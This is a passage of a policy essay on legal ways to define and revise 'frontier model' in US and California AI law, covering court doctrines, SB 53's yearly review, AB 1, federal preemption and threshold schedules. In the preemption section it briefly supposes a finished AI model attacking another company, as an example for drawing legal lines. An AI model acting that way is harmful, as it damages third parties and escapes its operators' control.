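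LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), a post written before the *Loper Bright* decision, expected the end of deference to affect AI more than most subjects, because courts had deferred to agencies most readily on technical questions in fast-changing fields. Justice Elena Kagan similarly warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would now play "a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers this warning somewhat overstated, because Congress can still tell an agency to define a term.

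Agencies can still win when courts don't defer to their reading of a statute. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied a 1968 definition of "firearm" to some kits of gun parts that buyers assemble at home. Seven justices read the statute for themselves and agreed that it covered at least some kits, because the definition included weapons that someone could "readily" convert to fire. The phrase "easily modified" in Executive Order 14110 might have helped an AI regulator in the same way, but it would also have given companies more to dispute.

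### Why an express grant of power is safer

If a statute expressly authorizes an agency to define "frontier model", a court asks only whether the agency's definition falls within the discretion that Congress granted, according to LawAI. The court does not have to find the best meaning of the phrase. If the statute only implies this power, the agency first has to prove that the power exists. The agency may also be more cautious about updating the definition because it fears losing that argument.

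Even a statute that expressly lets an agency update a definition can give it too little authority. Suppose a federal statute copied the performance test in the May 2024 text of SB 1047. If the statute didn't say who decides how much compute a model needs each year to meet that test, companies could challenge every new figure. If it authorized an agency to update only the compute threshold, the agency could lower the threshold to 10^24 operations but probably couldn't switch to a capability test.

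A broader grant avoids that problem but may not be clear enough for the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court first used that doctrine by name in 2022, when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* imagines a licensing statute that lets an agency set and update the "technical conditions" for frontier models. For ten years the agency uses a compute threshold. Then a new kind of AI appears that needs little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. A skeptical court might hold that "technical conditions" did not clearly authorize extending the licensing system so far.

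The nondelegation doctrine goes further, because it can invalidate the statute itself. Congress may not hand its legislative power to an agency, so it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a much stricter test, under which Congress would make the relevant policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. The Court didn't adopt it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a 6–3 majority used the existing test to uphold a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service.

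The safest grant of authority would therefore name the term, state the definition's purpose and list the kinds of test the agency may use. For example, Congress could authorize the Secretary of Commerce to redefine "frontier model" by training compute, measured capability or both, so that the term covers models able to cause mass casualties. A company could still dispute a particular threshold, but would find it hard to argue that Congress had not meant the Secretary to set one.

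### California's yearly review

These doctrines limit federal agencies, but California's courts apply state law to state agencies, so California could have given an agency broad power to update SB 53's definitions. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "large developer" by regulation. Legislators had removed that power by September to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required an agency to issue such updates every year, with a board's approval, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

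SB 53 instead asks for advice. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to change three definitions. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of such reports, shows no end date for this duty. The California Department of Technology reproduces the goal for each definition:

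- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers.

The first goal gives the department a strong reason to recommend a change, because Anthropic has disclosed that some of its frontier models used fewer than 10^26 operations. But a lower compute threshold would meet the act's criteria for the review, such as simplicity and outside verification, better than a capability test would. The department must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

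The review has two weaknesses. It does not have to consider the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", although the definition of an incident is the most likely reason OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. The department also considers only public comments received before June 1, 2026, so commenters could not address the break-in in July or Anthropic's disclosure in December. The department can still take both into account, because SB 53 requires it to assess recent developments.

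### The November report and AB 1

In September 2026, without waiting for the review, California Governor Newsom ordered a separate study of the state's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency published it on November 18 after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency office. Newsom describes its scope in several ways. The state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies", require independent oversight of "powerful AI models" and gain authority to shut down "dangerous systems" in an emergency.

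A statute would have to define these groups more precisely. Standards for all AI companies would need no threshold, but they could apply to a start-up that makes a scheduling app. "Powerful" raises the same difficulty as "advanced", because both require a comparison. "Dangerous" may be the right test for an emergency shutdown, when officials are assessing a particular model, but developers can't use it before training to find out whether they will have duties.

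Mowshowitz writes that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, and its companion, SB 27, implement the November recommendations and in some places go further. AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, which would cover more of the strongest models, at least for a time. According to her office, it would also define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

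Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this one would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product and exclude a university with a large hospital but a small AI budget.

AB 1 would change definitions that the Department of Technology is still reviewing. The bill was introduced on December 7, less than four weeks before the department's first report was due, and the report could still influence it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wants the law to cover more companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Newsom planned an executive order to begin the administrative work before any bill passed. Such an order can prepare agencies for a new definition but can't change the one in the statute. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to act quickly on AI legislation, Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)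 reports.

SB 27 itself fixes which models it covers, but Lifland and colleagues explain that from July 2027 the state's emergency office could add limits on the rate of AI progress or require developers to use a minimum amount of compute for safety. Officials could thus make the rules for covered models stricter without changing the definition.

### If Congress preempts state law

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, could stop California's revisions. It would override state and local laws "specifically regulating AI-model development" for three years after enactment, according to Newsweek. It could conflict with California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. A new threshold in AB 1 would have no effect on any duty that the federal act displaced. The Department of Technology might still have to write yearly recommendations about definitions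 that the state could no longer use.

How much this would preempt depends on another undefined phrase. A duty to test a model during training clearly regulates its development. A duty to report that a finished model has attacked another company is less clearly covered, and California could argue that it regulates the model's behavior or use. General laws on nuisance and unfair competition, which California used to sue OpenAI, would probably survive because they don't specifically regulate AI models.

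According to CSIS, the US government has stated that it wants a federal framework that can replace the patchwork of state laws, partly because this would reduce companies' compliance costs. One national definition would be easier to follow than several state ones, but only Congress or a federal agency could revise it. If the federal act fixed a compute threshold and Congress didn't change it for three years, efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 216. If Congress gave an agency the power to update the threshold, companies could challenge each change under the doctrines described above.

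Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America. If the federal floor were 10^26 operations, California could lower its threshold to 10^25. Developers would then have to follow the strictest state's definition, but a mistake in the federal definition would not leave the whole country without a rule.

### How quickly a definition should change

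*Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. A definition that officials can easily revise makes early action less risky, because they can correct a bad first threshold. But it makes planning harder for developers. If an agency lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations halfway through a six-month training run of 4 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have duties it hadn't planned for.

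A law can reduce this problem by applying each new threshold only to training runs that begin after a set date. Developers would then know the rule when they commit money to a run. The new threshold would not cover some strong models whose training began earlier, so the law would need an exception to the date rule for any that proved dangerous.

Another option is a threshold that falls on a published schedule. A statute could start at 10^25 operations and divide the figure by four every year, which would bring it to about 6 × 10^23 after two years. Companies could plan for the changes, and legislators would not need to pass a new law each time. But if algorithmic progress slowed, the threshold would soon cover universities and small firms with harmless models, so an agency would need the power to pause the schedule.

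The remaining objection is that unelected agency officials would decide which companies the law covers. The EU addresses this by letting elected politicians and national governments block a change after the Commission has made it. Congress can't copy that procedure exactly, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can override an agency's decision only by passing legislation that goes to the president. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires such legislation before any new definition takes effect. That keeps Congress in control but makes revising the definition about as slow as amending the statute.

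It would be better for the legislature to set limits, for example 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and let an agency change the threshold within them. The agency could act quickly on light duties, such as notifying the government about a model and reporting incidents. The legislature should vote on whether to extend shutdown orders or research limits to a new group of companies, because that is a larger decision.
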